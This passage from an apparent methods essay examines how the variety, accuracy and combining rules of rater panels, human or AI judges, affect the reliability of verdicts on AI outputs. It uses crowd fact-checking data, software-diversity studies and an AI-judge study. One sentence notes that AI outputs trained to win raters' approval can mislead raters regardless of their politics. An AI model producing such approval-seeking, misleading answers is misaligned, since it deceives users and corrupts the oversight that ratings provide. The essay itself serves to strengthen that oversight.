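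These results compare balanced crowds with professionals, so they don't show how much the political balance contributed. Tech Policy Press' *A Modest Ox* describes a more direct comparison. Researchers collected 12,883 judgments of 135 popular articles from low-quality news sites, some left-leaning, some right-leaning and some neither. About 90 American adults judged each article within three days of its publication. The researchers then grouped the raters into many crowds and measured how often each crowd's most common verdict matched that of professional fact-checkers.

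| Who judged the articles | Agreement with the fact-checkers' verdict |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen crowds | Below 63% |
| Ideologically balanced crowds | Below 63% |
| Crowds with high political knowledge | 64% |
| One fact-checker, compared with the others | 72.8% |

Balancing the crowds politically doesn't seem to have helped much. But a random group of Americans is usually mixed already, so this is a weak test of what balance adds to a one-sided pool. A better test would compare balanced crowds with all-liberal or all-conservative ones.

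The researchers suggest several reasons why these crowds did worse than those of Allen and colleagues. These crowds judged newer articles, all from low-quality sites, and read each one in full instead of just the headline and opening. The researchers also point out that people who write false stories try to make them believable. Some of these stories may mislead people whatever their politics, as may AI outputs trained to win raters' approval.

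### How accurate the added raters must be

Adding raters who make different errors can still make a panel worse if they make too many. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of a manager who combines the best programming method with a very different but much less reliable one. The second method may fail mostly on other inputs, but it can still fail so often on the inputs that are difficult for the first method that two programs made with the first method would be safer. But two mediocre methods that fail on different inputs can be safer together than the two best methods.

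Suppose a developer averages scores from a large panel with a ρw of 0.4, then replaces half of the panel with raters from a second group that has the same ρw. The table shows how large the standard deviation of the new raters' errors can be before the change makes the average less accurate.

| Correlation between groups (ρb) | Equal weight for every rater | Best weight for each group |
|---|---|---|
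| 0.1 | 1.5 times as large | 4 times as large |
| 0.3 | 1.14 times as large | 1.33 times as large |

Adding raters whose errors are similar to those of the existing group helps only if the new raters are almost as accurate. Much less accurate raters can help if their errors are very different, but the developer must know how accurate they are to weight them correctly.

Kohli's study of AI judges shows that a panel can do worse than its best member. On one of the language datasets, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 84.2 percent of the time, but the majority vote of all nine models was right only 77.7 percent. On another, removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, although Gemini was about as accurate as the average judge. Its errors were highly correlated with those of two other judges, so its vote often strengthened a wrong majority.

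### When a majority vote wastes the difference

Even accurate and varied raters may not improve the verdict if the developer uses a majority vote. Suppose 10 percent of items require medical knowledge, another 10 percent legal knowledge and another 10 percent programming knowledge. Doctors, lawyers and programmers are always right about their own field and always wrong about the other two. Everyone is right about the remaining 70 percent.

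| | Three doctors | A doctor, a lawyer and a programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Each rater's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Effective number of raters | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Accuracy of the majority | 80% | 70% |
| Wrong majority verdicts that a rater objects to | None | All |

The mixed panel is less accurate because the two people who don't know the field outvote the one who does, whereas the three doctors at least get the medical items right. Variety makes the errors less correlated here, but it also makes the majority wrong more often.

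Littlewood and colleagues report the same problem with software. If a system needs two of three programs to work, using three different methods can be worse than using one method three times, even if the methods are equally reliable on average. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for choosing the best combination in such systems without relying on conditions that nobody can check in practice.

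A majority vote works well when only a minority of raters make each error. If doctors, lawyers and programmers each misunderstood a different tenth of the items and got everything else right, a majority vote among them would always be right. Adding a group to a large panel helps on items where the new group turns a wrong majority into a right one, and hurts on items where it does the opposite.

The developer can avoid the problem with a different rule. It could send each item to a rater with the relevant knowledge, although someone would first have to recognize what knowledge the item requires. It could also review every item on which the panel disagrees. In the example, those items make up 30 percent of the total and include all of the majority's errors. With three doctors, this review would miss the errors because the doctors would not disagree on those items.

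Variety has a clearer advantage when a single objection is enough to reject an output. Littlewood and Miller proved that when a system works as long as one of its programs works, it is best, all else being equal, to spread the programs as evenly as possible across the available methods. With five programs and three methods, a 2–2–1 split is better than 3–1–1. By the same reasoning, a developer with three groups of raters and panels of five should use a 2–2–1 split if it wants someone to notice each bad output. Rejecting outputs on a single objection also rejects more good ones, so the developer should check the objections.

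### Which kind of variety to choose

Suppose a chatbot tells a landlord in Berlin that he can ask a tenant for a deposit of four months' rent. German law allows at most three, but most raters on the panel don't know this and accept the answer. The table compares five ways to vary the panel.

| Kind of variety | How it could reveal the error | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic | Someone who has rented in Germany may know the limit | Many tenants don't know it |
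| Professional | A German housing lawyer should know it | Other raters may outvote the lawyer |
| Vendor | Another vendor may give raters time to look it up | Both vendors may set the same deadline |
| Guideline | Another version may require a source for legal claims | Both teams may overlook legal claims |
| Method of checking | Some raters may have to find the law before reading the answer | They may all find the same outdated page |

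Recruiting for demographic variety is usually an indirect way to get knowledge that a rater pool lacks. Age, gender and country of residence predict individual judgments poorly, so a developer that needs raters familiar with German renting rules would do better to test for that knowledge than to recruit by nationality. Demographic variety is more useful when the developer doesn't know what its raters are missing, or when it wants to know how different groups feel about an answer. In the second case, variety gives the developer better information about opinions but doesn't reduce errors.

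Professional variety can supply knowledge that no amount of effort by the existing raters would replace, but only in the relevant field.

Using several vendors changes deadlines, pay and recruitment at once, but the vendors may have similar practices. Kohli's AI judges are a rough comparison. Choosing one judge per company didn't make their errors more independent. The correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and averaged 0.39 for models from different companies. In the formula for several groups, this difference raises the ceiling only from 2.3 to 2.6, however many companies the developer uses. The 0.44 figure comes from only two pairs of models, and vendors' raters may differ more than companies' models do.

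Giving two groups of raters different guidelines can reveal errors that come from the written rules. But if neither version tells raters to look up legal claims, both groups will probably accept the claim about the four-month deposit.

Varying how raters check answers seems most promising for factual and technical errors. Broomell and Budescu found that people who rely on different cues still reach similar judgments if the cues are correlated. A German tenant and an American student may both trust the answer because it is fluent and confident. A rater who has to find the legal limit before seeing the answer relies on different evidence, whatever her background. To check a program, some raters could read the code, others test it, and others try to make it fail.

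The developer can also test variety in rating methods more easily than variety in raters' backgrounds. It can randomly assign raters from the same pool to different methods, so any difference in their errors comes from the method. It can't randomly assign someone to be a lawyer or to have grown up in Germany, and raters who differ in those ways may also differ in many others.

The case for varied methods is mostly theoretical, though. None of the experiments above varied the pool of people judging AI outputs and measured how correlated their errors were. The methods must also suit the item, since looking things up won't help raters judge whether a poem is moving.

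### Costs of keeping raters different

A varied pool can make scores harder to compare over time. Suppose one group gives a model's answers an average score of 6.5 and another gives the same answers 5.5. If the first group's share of the ratings rises from 50 to 70 percent, the model's average rises from 6.0 to 6.2, although its answers haven't improved. The developer can prevent this by using the same mix of groups every time it compares models.

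Training all raters the same way makes their ratings more consistent but can remove the variety the developer sought. If the developer trains two groups of raters with the same examples, the raters become more careful and the groups more alike, but everyone also learns some of the developer's own mistakes.

| Variance of errors | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by everyone | 0.5 | 1.2 |
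| Shared within each group | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Personal | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| One rater | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Average of 4 raters, 2 per group | 2.0 | 1.85 |
| Average of 10 raters, 5 per group | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Average of 20 raters, 10 per group | 1.4 | 1.45 |

The training makes individual raters much more accurate and the panel of four slightly more accurate. It doesn't help the panel of ten, and it makes the panel of twenty slightly less accurate because it gives raters shared errors in place of errors that averaging across groups would have reduced. Most developers use only a few raters per item, so common training may still be worthwhile for them. Shared errors are a bigger concern for developers who use the ratings to train a reward model, which works like a very large panel.

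Keeping groups apart can also prevent them from correcting the developer's mistakes. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided not to use separately written software on its 777 aircraft because separate development would have limited communication between software and system engineers, which the company relied on to find errors in the requirements. Similarly, raters who can't ask questions may all guess what an unclear rule means.

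Knight and Leveson had students email their questions and replied in writing, which prevented hints from slipping out in conversation. They sent an answer to everyone only if the question revealed a general flaw in the specification. A developer could handle raters' questions the same way instead of answering them in a shared chat room. This would stop casual advice from spreading, though a mistaken correction could still mislead everyone.

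Recruiting and managing several groups also costs money that the developer could spend on better raters or more careful checks. A trial on gold items, like the earlier one for comparing vendors, can help the developer decide whether a new group is worth adding. Kohli's estimate of the effective number of judges stabilized at about 200 items, so that is a reasonable size to start with, although a trial with human raters may need more.

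The gold items must include subjects that the current raters might get wrong, or the trial won't show whether the new group knows something the others don't. The developer should also form mixed panels from the recorded verdicts and apply the combining rule it will use in practice. In the example with the doctor, lawyer and programmer, the mixed panel would look better by its effective number of raters, but this test would show that its majority was wrong more often.
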